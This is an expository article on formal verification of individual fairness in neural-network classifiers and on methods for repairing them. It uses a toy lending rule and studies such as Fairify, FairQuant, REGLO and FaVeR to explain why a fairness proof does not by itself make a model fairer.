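# Verifying a model's fairness and repairing it: why a proof does not by itself make a model fairer

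## What verifying a model's fairness means, and what improving it means

Fairness verification uses mathematical proof to find out whether a machine-learning model treats similar people alike. It applies mainly to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", and it matters most where the cases are people, as in lending, hiring and criminal justice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes fairness as preventing unjustified disparities in a model's outcomes across individuals or groups. Such disparities can come from historical data that reflect social inequality, or from how people collected and labelled the data.

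A verifier is a program that takes a finished model and a precise definition of fairness and tries to determine whether the model satisfies the definition. It does not change the model. If a verifier proves that a bank's credit model discriminates by sex, applicants still get the same decisions as before.

### The trained model

A classifier is a function that takes a person's attributes and returns a decision. Most of the research on fairness verification concerns neural networks, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs match the recorded outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. They do not change after training, and *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022),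 a verifier for trained networks, treats them as constant real numbers. A network with different weights is a different function, even if it has the same layers and is used for the same task.

A very small model is enough to show most of what follows. Suppose a lender looks at two inputs: income, which runs from 0 to 10 in some unit, and g, which is 0 or 1 and records the applicant's sex. The lender approves a loan if

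income + 2g ≥ 5.

The weights here are 1 and 2. An applicant with g = 1 needs an income of 3 to get a loan, and an applicant with g = 0 needs an income of 5.

In this model, g is a sensitive attribute (many papers say "protected attribute"), meaning an input such as race, sex or age that should not change the decision. People choose which attributes count as sensitive, often with discrimination law in mind, and the verifier does not check their choice.

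### Definitions of fairness

Individual fairness in its strict form says that two people who differ only in sensitive attributes always get the same decision. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write x for a person's other attributes and s for the sensitive ones, and require that, for every x and every pair of values s₁ and s₂,

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂).

The lender's model breaks this rule for incomes from 3 up to but not including 5. At an income of 4, the applicant with g = 1 gets the loan and the applicant with g = 0 does not. At an income of 2 the lender refuses both, and at 7 it approves both, so the model follows the rule at those incomes.

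The strict form covers only people who match exactly on everything else. If one applicant earns slightly more than the other, the pair falls outside it. Biswas and Rajan therefore also use a relaxed form, which extends the same demand to people whose other attributes differ by up to a small amount, epsilon. No two people x and x′ may satisfy all three of these conditions:

- |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every non-sensitive attribute i
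- they differ in at least one sensitive attribute
- f(x) ≠ f(x′)

The relaxed form counts people as similar even if they differ slightly, for example by up to five years in age. The name can mislead, because counting more people as similar makes the requirement harder for the model to meet. Every model that meets the relaxed form also meets the strict form, but the reverse is not true.

The lender example shows how much stricter the relaxed form can be. Suppose the lender stops using g and approves everyone with an income of at least 5, and suppose epsilon is 0.5. An applicant with income 4.8 and g = 0 is refused, while one with income 5.1 and g = 1 is approved, which violates the relaxed form. Moving the cut-off does not help, because the applicant at income 4 with g = 0 must get the same decision as the one at 4.5 with g = 1, who must get the same decision as the one at 5 with g = 0, and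 so on along the whole range. If income can take any value between 0 and 10, only a model that approves everyone or refuses everyone satisfies the relaxed form for every possible applicant.

The metric form is older than the verifiers and deals with cut-offs differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, let the classifier decide partly by chance, so that M(x) is a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes for person x. They also assume a distance d(x, y) between people, specific to the task, which is close to 0 for people who are alike for that purpose. The requirement is

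D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. With only two outcomes, a standard choice of D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

For the lender, let the distance be the gap in income divided by 10, ignoring g. Two applicants with an income of 4 are then at distance 0 and must have the same chance of approval, so the original model fails. A cut-off at 5 that ignores g also fails, because incomes of 4.9 and 5 are at distance 0.01 but have approval chances of 0 and 1. A lottery that approves each applicant with probability income/10 would pass. Dwork and colleagues regard justifying the assumption that such a distance is available as one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect that a regulator would typically impose the distance or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The strict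 and relaxed forms need only a list of sensitive attributes and some tolerances, which partly explains why people who build verifiers favour them.

Group fairness compares statistics across groups rather than comparing individuals. Under statistical parity, for example, the people a model approves have the same demographic make-up as the population it draws on. Dwork and colleagues give several examples in which statistical parity holds but the outcome is blatantly unfair to an individual.

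### What a verifier returns

A verifier returns either a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds over a stated set of inputs, or a counterexample, which is a pair of similar inputs that the model treats differently. If it finds neither within the time allowed, it reports "undecided". In the lender example, checking the strict form would produce a counterexample such as income 4 with g = 0 and income 4 with g = 1.

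Terminology varies between papers. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, call a model "falsified" only if it treats every such pair differently, and "undecided" if it treats only some of them differently. For undecided models, their program also computes the percentage of possible inputs for which it can prove the decision fair. The lender's model would score 80%, since its decision depends on g only for incomes between 3 and 5. The percentage doesn't account for how many people have each income, so if most applicants earned between 3 and 5, most decisions would depend on g.

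A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. Zhang and Sun write soundness as a one-way implication, so any model the verifier certifies is fair, but a fair model may still come back undecided. Soundness separates verification from testing, in which someone runs the model on many pairs of inputs and looks for a difference. A tester who tried the lender's model at incomes of 1, 2, 6 and 9 would find nothing wrong. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapt a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to argue that testing can show that discrimination is present but never that it is absent. A verifier can show that it is absent because it reasons about whole regions of inputs at once, using constraint solvers or bounds on the model's output.

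A local guarantee holds near particular inputs, and a global guarantee holds over every possible input. The lender's model satisfies a local guarantee at an income of 7, where g makes no difference, but it can never satisfy a global one. In research, a headline claim of "provable fairness" may refer to either kind. For example, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, guarantee equal decisions among all the people similar to each member of a chosen set. They separately measure how much everyone else benefits.

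Global certificates are rare for models trained only for accuracy. Zhang and Sun report that, of Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks, 19 had violations, six were undecided and none were certified. Running a verifier on an ordinary model is therefore likely to produce a counterexample or no answer.

### One certificate, three different lenders

The lender now has its counterexample at an income of 4. Running the verifier again does not change the model, so the verifier will find the same pair or another from the same band of incomes. Ma and colleagues make this complaint about both testing and verification, and Zhang and Sun make it about verification. Someone has to change the model to get a different result.

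Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, set out the two tasks as separate mathematical problems. In verification, the question is whether a violating pair exists. In repair, the model f and a violating pair (x, x′) are the starting point, and the task is to find a changed model f′ for which

f′(x) = f′(x′).

That equation doesn't specify which decision the two people should share. The lender can satisfy it at an income of 4 by approving both applicants or by refusing both. The table shows the results of three possible changes, assuming that incomes in each group are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

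| Lender's rule | Approval rate, g = 0 | Approval rate, g = 1 | Verifier's answer (strict form, all inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: income + 2g ≥ 5 | 50% | 70% | Counterexample |
| Ignore g, approve from 5 | 50% | 50% | Certificate |
| Ignore g, approve from 3 | 70% | 70% | Certificate |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | Certificate |

Approving from 5 takes loans away from applicants with g = 1 and incomes between 3 and 5, and it does not help the applicants with g = 0 whom the old rule disadvantaged. Approving from 3 gives loans to those g = 0 applicants and changes nothing for the others, though the lender takes on borrowers it used to turn away. Refusing everyone removes the discrimination but also ends all lending. All three models receive the same certificate, so further verification against the same property would not rank them.

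Under these definitions, a model is fair if it treats similar people alike, whether it treats them well or badly. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a small hiring network that has 60 possible applicants. The network rejects an applicant with the lowest interview score and five years' experience whether that person is a man or a woman, so it counts as fair for that applicant, just as it does when it accepts both the man and the woman. Dwork and colleagues observe that mapping everyone to the same outcome always satisfies the metric form of the definition. Zhang and Sun begin training from a network with every weight at zero because it is provably fair.

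Unlike verifying a model's fairness, improving it requires choosing which decisions should replace the unfair ones. Researchers usually use accuracy to make that choice. Ma and colleagues keep a small set of training data to preserve the model's original performance, and Fayyazi and colleagues reject a change to the network if it reduces accuracy too much. Zhang and Sun say that a trained model should have adequate utility as well as fairness, but their formal problem statement contains only the fairness condition, so a model that refuses everyone would satisfy it.

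Measuring accuracy is a sensible way to rule out a lender that refuses everyone, but it is less useful for choosing between a cut-off of 3 and a cut-off of 5. That choice depends on whether applicants in the disputed band repay their loans, and the lender has repayment records only for those with g = 1, because under the old rule it never lent to the others.

### The public datasets

Researchers test most of these methods on the same four public datasets, three of which come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine. Adult census income, listed there as *Adult* (1996), holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit, listed as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), sorts 1,000 people into good and bad credit risks. *Bank Marketing* (2012) has 45,211 records from a Portuguese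 bank's telephone campaigns and is used to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. The fourth dataset, Compas, comes from the news organisation ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), compared a commercial tool's risk scores for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years.

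Much of their popularity comes from habit. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of several hundred articles, counted 118 that used Adult, 81 Compas, 35 German Credit and 19 Bank Marketing. It also lists serious flaws in the first three. The $50,000 income threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and measures of accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to it. The outcome in Compas is a new arrest, which depends on where and how the police work as well as on who commits crimes.

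Researchers cannot recover applicants' sex from the German Credit dataset, because one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) corrects the documentation but cannot restore the missing information. Results that treat sex as the sensitive attribute in German Credit therefore deserve little weight.

What an accuracy figure means also depends on the balance of outcomes in the dataset. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) points out that a model that gives everyone the same answer on Adult is right for 75.4% of the test cases and is perfectly fair by any individual definition. The accuracy of such a model, its majority-class accuracy, is 70% on German Credit, where 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks. The class balances in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) put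 it at 89% for Bank Marketing and 54% for Compas. A certified model with 89% accuracy on Bank Marketing may therefore just be giving everyone the same answer.

Researchers respond in four ways to the fact that a proof does not by itself make a model fairer. Some verify finished models anyway, because the people who decide whether to use a model need to know what it does. Others repair the model after a verifier finds a violation. A third group prefers to train the model to be fair from the start, so that there are fewer violations to find afterwards. A fourth group doubts that making equal decisions for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute is the right property to prove.

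## The case for verifying the finished model

The people who approve a model, such as a bank's risk managers or a regulator, need to know whether it discriminates before anyone applies for a loan. Only a proof can rule discrimination out, because there are far too many possible applicants to test them all. According to Kim and colleagues, the attributes in the German Credit dataset allow more than 435 trillion possible applicants.

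Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, show that testing on samples can miss bias. In each of 100 rounds, they drew 100 people from the dataset, changed each person's sensitive attribute at random, and counted how many decisions changed. For four of the eight small networks trained on Bank Marketing, where age was the sensitive attribute, they reported a rate of zero. They then searched those four networks with a constraint solver and found a violation in every one.

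The bank can still conclude from 10,000 draws without a change that violations are rare among people who resemble its past customers. The solver also covers the rare cases, which matter more to a bank that decides about millions of people or starts lending to a different population.

Verification also needs less data. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that training and test data are often proprietary, and that a test sample may not represent the whole population. A verifier needs only the network's weights and the permitted range of each attribute. An outside auditor could therefore check a lender's model without seeing customer records, although the lender would have to hand over the weights.

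When the property fails, the counterexample is evidence that anyone can check by running the model on both people, without trusting or understanding the verifier. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer from an earlier interview study who said that a hundred examples of a severe problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept the problem and solve it.

Some counterexamples describe implausible people, because the verifier counts every combination of values within the permitted ranges as a possible applicant. Biswas and Rajan give one pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A manager could reasonably worry less about that pair than about two people in their thirties.

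### How Fairify searches for a violation

Biswas and Rajan's program, Fairify, was the first to check the individual fairness of trained neural networks with a constraint solver. The solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist.

Fairness here is a comparison between two people, so Fairify gives the solver two copies of the network with identical weights, one for each person. It then lists the conditions for a violation of the strict form: both people's attributes are within the permitted ranges, the two people differ only in the sensitive attribute, and one copy's output is positive while the other's is negative.

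These conditions describe a violation of fairness, so any values the solver finds that meet them are a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the model is fair.

For example, the rule used by the lender from the previous section amounts to approving an applicant unless the score income + 2g − 5 is negative. The score is income − 5 for an applicant with g = 0 and income − 3 for one with g = 1. The solver needs an income at which the first score is negative and the second is positive, and any income between 3 and 5 will do. If the lender drops g from the rule, both scores become income − 5, so the solver can prove that they never have opposite signs.

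A neural network is harder to verify because each ReLU unit is either on or off (outputting zero), depending on the input. If we fix which units are on, the network reduces to one weighted sum and the conditions are easy to check. But this isn't known in advance, so the solver may have to try every combination of on and off units. A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a quadrillion when n is 50.

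Solvers can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but not enough. Biswas and Rajan first gave an ordinary solver 30 hours on each of their 25 networks, and it reached an answer for only one. Fairify shrinks the problem in three steps.

Fairify partitions the input space into boxes by splitting the range of each attribute, then runs the solver on each box separately. Biswas and Rajan used 510 boxes for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. A counterexample in any box shows that the model is unfair, but certifying the model as fair requires a proof for every box. Partitioning alone did no better than the ordinary solver, because the solver still had to analyze the full network for each box.

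**Sound pruning** removes units that never switch on within a small box. Suppose a unit computes income − 2 × debt + 1, and a box contains incomes from 0 to 3 and debts from 4 to 6. The largest value the unit can reach is 3 − 8 + 1 = −4, so ReLU always turns its value into zero. Removing the unit doesn't change the model's output for anyone in that box. Fairify does this arithmetic layer by layer and sends the units it cannot settle to the solver one at a time. On average, it removed between 11% and 96% of the units, depending on the network. Removing 40 units out of 50 would cut the number of combinations from about a quadrillion to 1,024.

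If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify uses heuristic pruning, which removes more units on weaker evidence. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, notes which units never switch on, and removes those with the smallest recorded values. Such a unit might still switch on for an input outside the sample. The smaller network may therefore decide differently from the original, so a certificate from this step holds only for the smaller network.

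Biswas and Rajan answer that the owner can deploy the smaller network instead, and they report no loss of accuracy, but this works only if the owner does deploy it. A counterexample from this step is less of a problem, since running the original network on the same two people shows whether it is real.

### The test on 25 networks

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks trained on Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult, most of them from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and models. The largest had about 300 units. The 19 violations and six undecided results that Zhang and Sun cite come from a first run with a 30-minute limit per network. For the six undecided networks, Biswas and Rajan then doubled the time limit and used smaller boxes, and Fairify proved three of them unfair. This left 22 networks unfair, three undecided and none certified.

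In the first run, Fairify reached an answer for 19 of the 25 models and found a violation in each of those 19. The paper describes them as "verified", a word it uses for any model on which Fairify reached an answer, so readers can get the false impression that these models were found to be fair.

The test gives good evidence that ordinary training does not produce strictly fair networks. It gives much weaker evidence about how unfair each network is, because a network fails after one violation. Fairify worked through all 201 boxes for two of the German Credit networks. It found violations in 195 boxes for one network and two for the other, but both count as unfair. On Adult, it reached fewer than 1% of the boxes for 11 of the 12 networks.

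### What later verifiers changed

Kim and colleagues' FairQuant replaces the solver with bounds on the network's output. For each box, it calculates a range that must contain every output for women, and another for men. If both ranges are positive, or both are negative, sex cannot change any decision in the box, and FairQuant certifies the box. If either range includes both positive and negative values, FairQuant cuts the box in half along the attribute that affects the output most and repeats the check on each half.

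Their small hiring network shows the effect of one cut. Over all 60 possible applicants, the output ranged from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges included positive and negative values, so they could not certify any pairs. The cut separated out the applicants with interview scores of 4 or 5, whose outputs were all positive, and this certified 12 of the 30 pairs at once.

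Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks and on seven larger ones trained on Compas, with up to 10,000 units. FairQuant took between a hundredth of a second and eight minutes per network. It found counterexamples in all 32, including the three that Fairify never decided, and it certified between 19% and 99.8% of each network's possible inputs. For one German Credit network, FairQuant certified 58% of the inputs in under seven seconds, while Fairify certified 3% in eight minutes.

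Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size, but a full certificate is still hard to obtain. Even the high percentages need careful interpretation, because a network that gives almost everyone the same answer will rarely change it on account of age. The two highest of the 32 belong to German Credit networks with accuracies of 69% and 71%, about what a lender would get by calling everyone a good risk.

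The main measure that Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues use weights each region of the input space by how common its applicants are, so unlike FairQuant's percentage, it reflects the share of people whose decision would change. In 11 of their 16 trials, the fairest model was the same with and without the weights, which suggests that the unweighted measure is often good enough for ranking models. The weighted measure also takes a lot of computation because it requires a grid over the input space. With ten bins for each of 11 continuous attributes, the grid would have 100 billion regions.

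*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives a local guarantee instead. It takes one real person from the dataset, changes the sensitive attribute, lets the person's other numerical attributes vary by up to epsilon, and calculates every possible output. It scored nine networks by the share of 100 sampled people who received a certificate. With only the sensitive attribute changed, the scores ran from 74% to 89%, and checking all 100 people took less than a second. A proof adds little in that case, because running the network once for each value of the attribute gives the same result.

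The absolute scores may be unreliable. They imply that changing the recorded sex alters the decision for about a quarter of German Credit applicants, whereas Huang and colleagues found a rate of 1% to 2% in networks with the same layout. Tumlin and colleagues trained their own copies of the networks, which might explain part of the gap.

The proof becomes useful when the other attributes may vary too. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used *NNV3*, the newer version of the underlying tool, to check two networks trained on Adult. When only the sensitive attribute changed, they certified 89% of people for the smaller network and 87% for the larger. When the other attributes could also vary, at an epsilon of 0.10, the shares fell to 22% and 27%. The time per person rose from under a second to about 6 seconds for the smaller network and 99 seconds for the larger. The fall in certified shares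 fits the lender example, in which the relaxed form fails for anyone close to a cut-off.

Huang and colleagues combine testing with solving. Their method starts from a real person's data, records which units switch on, and uses a solver to look for a change in the sensitive attribute that would switch on a different set. Starting from 1,500 people, it found violations in 23 of Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks. Fairify had left five of those 23 networks undecided after 30 minutes, though Huang and colleagues' method missed a violation that Fairify found. On one network, the method ran for almost 17 hours without finding a violation, but this does not rule out violations involving people it did not start from.

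PyFair joins two copies of the network into one and tries to work through every combination of units, which would amount to a proof. Its developers tested it on five networks that they had deliberately made fair by setting every weight on the sensitive attribute to zero. Anyone who looked at the weights could see that these networks ignore age. Within 30 minutes, PyFair proved this for only two of them, which had nine and ten hidden units, and one of those proofs finished two seconds before the limit.

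A search that finds no violations is easily mistaken for proof that none exist. Akash and colleagues write that they certified two Bank Marketing networks in which their solver found no violations. Yet their comparison of tools shows that Fairify found violations in both networks. FairQuant also found more than 5,000 in each.

Huang and colleagues note that even a genuine proof applies to the model as the solver represents it, and does not automatically account for the rounding that happens when a computer runs the real model.

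### When a verdict changes the outcome for applicants

Zhang and Sun, like Ma and colleagues, object that verifiers "do not improve the fairness of the trained model itself". They are correct in the sense that verification does not change the model's weights. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues, for example, reduced unfairness by an average of 65.4% while losing less than 1% on a standard measure of accuracy. All of the improvement came from retraining the networks on altered data, and they used verification only to measure it.

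Besides a model's weights, however, applicants are affected by which model the bank uses and which cases it lets the model decide. A verdict can change both of these choices if somebody acts on it.

The simplest response is to refuse to use the model. Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation may use a provably fair model as it is, and should not use one that treats every pair differently. None of their 32 networks fell into either category, so somebody has to choose a threshold in between. A regulator cannot determine the right threshold from the proof. Kim and colleagues mention 80% of inputs as a possible requirement, which 20 of the 32 networks would meet, but only 12 would meet a requirement of 95%.

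Refusing a model also helps applicants only if its replacement is fairer. If the bank goes back to loan officers or to an old scoring formula that nobody has verified, discrimination could get worse.

Choosing between candidate models is a stronger answer to Zhang and Sun. The table shows four of the networks Kim and colleagues checked, all trained on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute.

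| Network | Accuracy | Share of inputs certified | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-1 | 85.2% | 90.7% | 6,151 |
| AC-5 | 85.2% | 19.1% | 71,012 |
| AC-4 | 84.9% | 24.8% | 61,324 |
| AC-9 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 5,470 |

AC-1 and AC-5 are equally accurate, but FairQuant certified almost five times as many inputs for AC-1. If an organisation had both, choosing AC-1 would mean that fewer people got a decision that depended on their sex, with no loss of accuracy and no change to either network. The true gap may be smaller than the one in the table, because the inputs that FairQuant did not certify are undecided rather than unfair. This approach also works only if the organisation has trained more than one network and considers fairness when choosing between them.

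The choice between models depends on the property the verifier checks. Tumlin and colleagues used FairNNV to compare three Adult networks with versions trained by adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict each person's sex from the first network's output and the first learns to prevent this. The debiased versions did better on all three measures of group fairness and lost at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, but their FairNNV scores were generally lower than those of the originals. Someone choosing by the verifier would therefore mostly keep the originals, despite their worse group fairness.

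Tumlin and colleagues suspect that debiasing fails for unusual people whom the training data barely covers. Measures of group and individual fairness can also conflict even without this failure. If applicants with g = 0 have lower incomes, a lender can equalise approval rates by giving them a lower cut-off, but this breaks the strict form of individual fairness.

An organisation can also restrict a model to cases covered by a certificate. Biswas and Rajan suggest that software could send each new case to a verified copy of the network. Their lender would keep its original rule for incomes below 3 and from 5 upwards, and send everyone in between to a loan officer. Applicants who differ only in g would take the same route. This removes the proven discrimination from the automated decisions, but the disputed cases now depend on an officer whose decisions no verifier has checked.

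Routing also needs wide coverage to be practical. For one Bank Marketing network, Fairify certified 108 of the 510 boxes in its allotted half hour, so most boxes would have gone to the fallback. FairQuant's higher percentages make routing more practical for some networks, but for AC-5 about four-fifths of the possible inputs would still need the fallback.

Finally, a developer can use the counterexamples to repair the model. Here the verifier supplies the material and a separate procedure changes the weights.

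### Choosing which counterexamples matter

A verifier can return thousands of counterexamples without showing which matter most. Akash and colleagues found that the solver behind Fairify often produces counterexamples that lie close together, so a developer who asks for a hundred may get the same problem a hundred times.

One proposal is to rank counterexamples by "discrimination clusters". The method scores one person under different combinations of sensitive attributes and sorts the scores into bands five percentage points wide. The number of different bands measures how arbitrarily the model treats that person. Scores in two bands show a small dependence on sensitive attributes. Scores in 19 of the 20 possible bands mean that the model can score the same person near 0% or near 100%, depending on those attributes.

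The severe cases are rare. In one Adult network, four-hour searches found an average of 2,245 counterexamples, about four of which reached the maximum of 19 bands. A verifier that stops at its first counterexample is unlikely to return one of those four.

The number of bands is still an imperfect measure of harm. Suppose the cut-off for a loan is 50%. An applicant whose score varies between 55% and 95% falls into many bands but always gets the loan. Another whose score varies between 49% and 51% falls into only two bands but is refused in the lower one. The measure also doesn't account for how many real people resemble the person in the example.

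Judging progress by the number of counterexamples can be misleading. Akash and colleagues retrained their networks on the discriminatory cases they had found, and the retrained versions often had fewer counterexamples but a higher maximum number of bands for a single person. In one Bank Marketing network, the average number of counterexamples fell from 1,608 to 264, while that maximum rose from six to nine.

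## The case for repairing a trained model after a violation is found

The obvious response to a counterexample is to add it to the training data and retrain the network, as Akash and colleagues did with mixed results. Repair methods instead change a limited part of the trained network, such as a few units or the last layer. Some also prove that the change worked.

### The argument against retraining

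Ma and colleagues object that retraining is expensive and needs the original training data, which an organisation may not have if the data are private or it got the model from another company. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues) makes the same argument and adds that retraining offers no guarantee. A developer can penalise unfairness during training, but nothing ensures the penalty falls to zero. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a programmer who fixes a bug can be reasonably certain that it has gone.

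Some faults also surface only once a model is in use. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) points out that developers usually design defences against specific threats and apply them before deployment, so these defences do little about failures nobody foresaw.

Saving training time is a weak reason to repair the small networks in these studies instead of retraining them. Fu and colleagues trained their German Credit network in 25.5 seconds and took another 51.8 seconds to repair it. Training time would matter more for a model that takes weeks to train, but Fu and colleagues say the verification tools they rely on only scale to networks of moderate size.

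The argument about data is stronger, although most repairs still need some data. Ma and colleagues use data on 100 people to repair the network and a few hundred more training records to keep its other decisions accurate. For Adult, this comes to 600 of about 38,000 training records, which a bank could probably replace with records of its own customers. For German Credit, it comes to 200 of 700.

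Repair should also leave most of the model's other decisions alone, so that a bank doesn't have to test everything again. Sun and colleagues define the best repair as the one that changes the fewest predictions. In practice, they measure this by the change in accuracy, but two equally accurate networks can still disagree about many applicants, because they can make their mistakes on different people.

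### Repairs without a guarantee

The simplest method is to continue training the network on records with the sensitive attribute flipped. The developer changes the attribute in each person's record and keeps the recorded outcome. For example, the lender from the earlier sections might have a customer with an income of 4 and g = 1 who repaid a loan. Flipping g creates a record of someone with an income of 4 and g = 0 who also repaid. The lender has never lent to such a person, so the method assumes that sex makes no difference to repayment.

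Other methods look for the units that cause the unfairness. CARE, a program by Sun and colleagues, holds each unit's output in turn at a fixed value and measures how far apart the network's scores are for pairs of people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. It selects the 10% of units with the largest effect, then tries many small changes to their weights, guided by a score that combines unfairness and error.

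In one network trained on the Adult dataset, CARE adjusted 13 units and reduced the gap between men's and women's chances of a favourable prediction from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Across three networks, it reduced such gaps by 61.9% on average.

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) finds the paths through the network that rely on sensitive attributes and retrains those paths on the people who trigger them. *RUNNER* (Li, Cao and colleagues) identifies the units responsible for unfairness faster, by calculating how sensitive the gap between groups is to each unit's weights. It then retrains the network with a penalty whenever those units respond differently to different groups. Because retraining can make other units unfair, it repeats the process. *RUNNER* reports fairness improvements of up to 79.3%.

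*NeuFair* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) switches off some of a network's units and leaves the rest unchanged. There are too many combinations of units to try them all, so it searches by simulated annealing, which changes one unit at a time and keeps any change that helps. To avoid getting stuck, the search sometimes accepts a harmful change, but less often as it goes on. On seven networks, NeuFair reduced unfairness by up to 69%, with one reported failure.

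FairNeuron, RUNNER and NeuFair aim to improve group fairness, so they do not directly address a verifier's counterexample, which concerns two individuals. The FairNNV comparison showed that a change that improves group fairness can worsen individual fairness.

*Dissecting Global Search*, a 2025 paper, introduces GRFT, a testing method that uses a genetic algorithm to find individuals whom a network treats unfairly. It also presents a repair method based on the same search, which trains the network to make its outputs for each of these individuals closer to its outputs for similar people. *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, a results page from the same project, reports that the search still finds many discriminatory cases in networks that other methods have repaired.

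These repairs can also make a model less fair. Ma and colleagues tested CARE and training on flipped attributes on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Each method increased the share of people treated unfairly in three combinations. For Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, training on flipped attributes raised this share from 4.15% to 5.56%, or about 690 more people. For German Credit with sex as the sensitive attribute, the share rose from 2.6% to 4.3%, though that dataset's information on sex is unreliable.

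The same method worked well where the original bias was large. For Compas with age as the sensitive attribute, it cut the share from 44.86% to 4.83%. Developers therefore have to measure fairness again after using one of these methods.

### REGLO: finding where the score changes too steeply

Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the problem of changing a network so that the new version provably meets a specification. Fairness is an awkward specification because it concerns pairs of people and does not specify which decision is right. Fu and colleagues describe REGLO (2024) as the first repair method with guarantees for properties that compare two inputs.

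REGLO limits how much the network's score can change when only the sensitive attribute changes. Suppose raising an applicant's age from 20 to 70 changes the score by 0.5. The average change is 0.01 per year, so at some age in between the score must change at least that fast. Any violation therefore implies a steep slope somewhere, so REGLO can search for single points with a steep slope instead of pairs of people.

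A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions where the same units are on, and the slope is constant within each region. REGLO collects the regions that are too steep and calculates the smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings the score differences in those regions within the limit. The change can make the slope steeper elsewhere, so REGLO repeats the search and repair until no region is too steep.

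For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues prove that this process ends with a network that meets the limit everywhere. The proof relies partly on the fact that a repair always exists, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero gives everyone the same score. REGLO looks for the smallest change, so it will usually find a better repair, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a useless model.

The guarantee also depends on finding every steep region. In their German Credit experiment, with age as the sensitive attribute, Fu and colleagues found steep regions by random sampling, which can miss some, and repaired 30 of them. They wanted age to change the score by no more than 0.01. The verifier's upper bound on the change fell from 12.5 to 0.29, and the largest change they found fell from 1.31 to 0.028. The repaired network depended on age much less than the original but still missed the target.

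Meeting the target would not guarantee equal decisions either, because two people whose scores differ by 0.01 can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

### FaVeR: repairing one counterexample at a time

FaVeR, which Fayyazi and colleagues presented in 2025, combines a verifier and a repair method in a loop:

1. A solver searches for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, FaVeR certifies the network and stops.
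2. FaVeR runs the network on both people in the counterexample and scores each unit by how differently it responds to them. It selects every unit that scores at least halfway between the lowest and highest scores.
3. Starting from the last layer and working backward, it reduces the selected units' weights, with larger reductions for units with higher scores. It undoes any change that would move the network's prediction error too far from its original level.
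4. It returns to the solver with the changed network.

FaVeR starts from the last layer because changes there usually have the largest effect on the output, so smaller changes are enough.

The published formula lowers each weight by a share of its size. If the share is 10%, a weight of 2 becomes 1.8 and a weight of −2 becomes −2.2. Positive weights therefore shrink, as expected, but negative weights grow in magnitude.

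The lender's rule shows what this can do. The rule approves an applicant if income + 2g − 5 is at least zero, and the counterexample is the pair of applicants with an income of 4. Lowering each number in the rule by 10% of its size gives

0.9 × income + 1.8g − 5.5 ≥ 0.

At an income of 4, the two scores are now −1.9 and −0.1, so the lender refuses both applicants and the counterexample is gone. But g still changes the decision for incomes between about 4.1 and 6.1, a band as wide as the original one, which ran from 3 to 5. The lender also approves fewer people in both groups than before.

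FaVeR changes each unit at most once. The lender's rule has only one unit, so the loop would stop here without a certificate. A real network has more units to adjust, including some that may respond mainly to the sensitive attribute, so FaVeR has a better chance of removing the bias.

Fayyazi and colleagues prove that a small enough change to a selected unit brings the outputs for the current pair closer together. In the lender example, the gap between the two scores falls from 2 to 1.8. The proof assumes that lowering the unit's weights pulls the two outputs together. The score in step 2 doesn't show whether this is true, because it measures only how differently a unit responds, not in which direction. A unit that partly cancels the bias could also get a high score, and weakening it would widen the gap.

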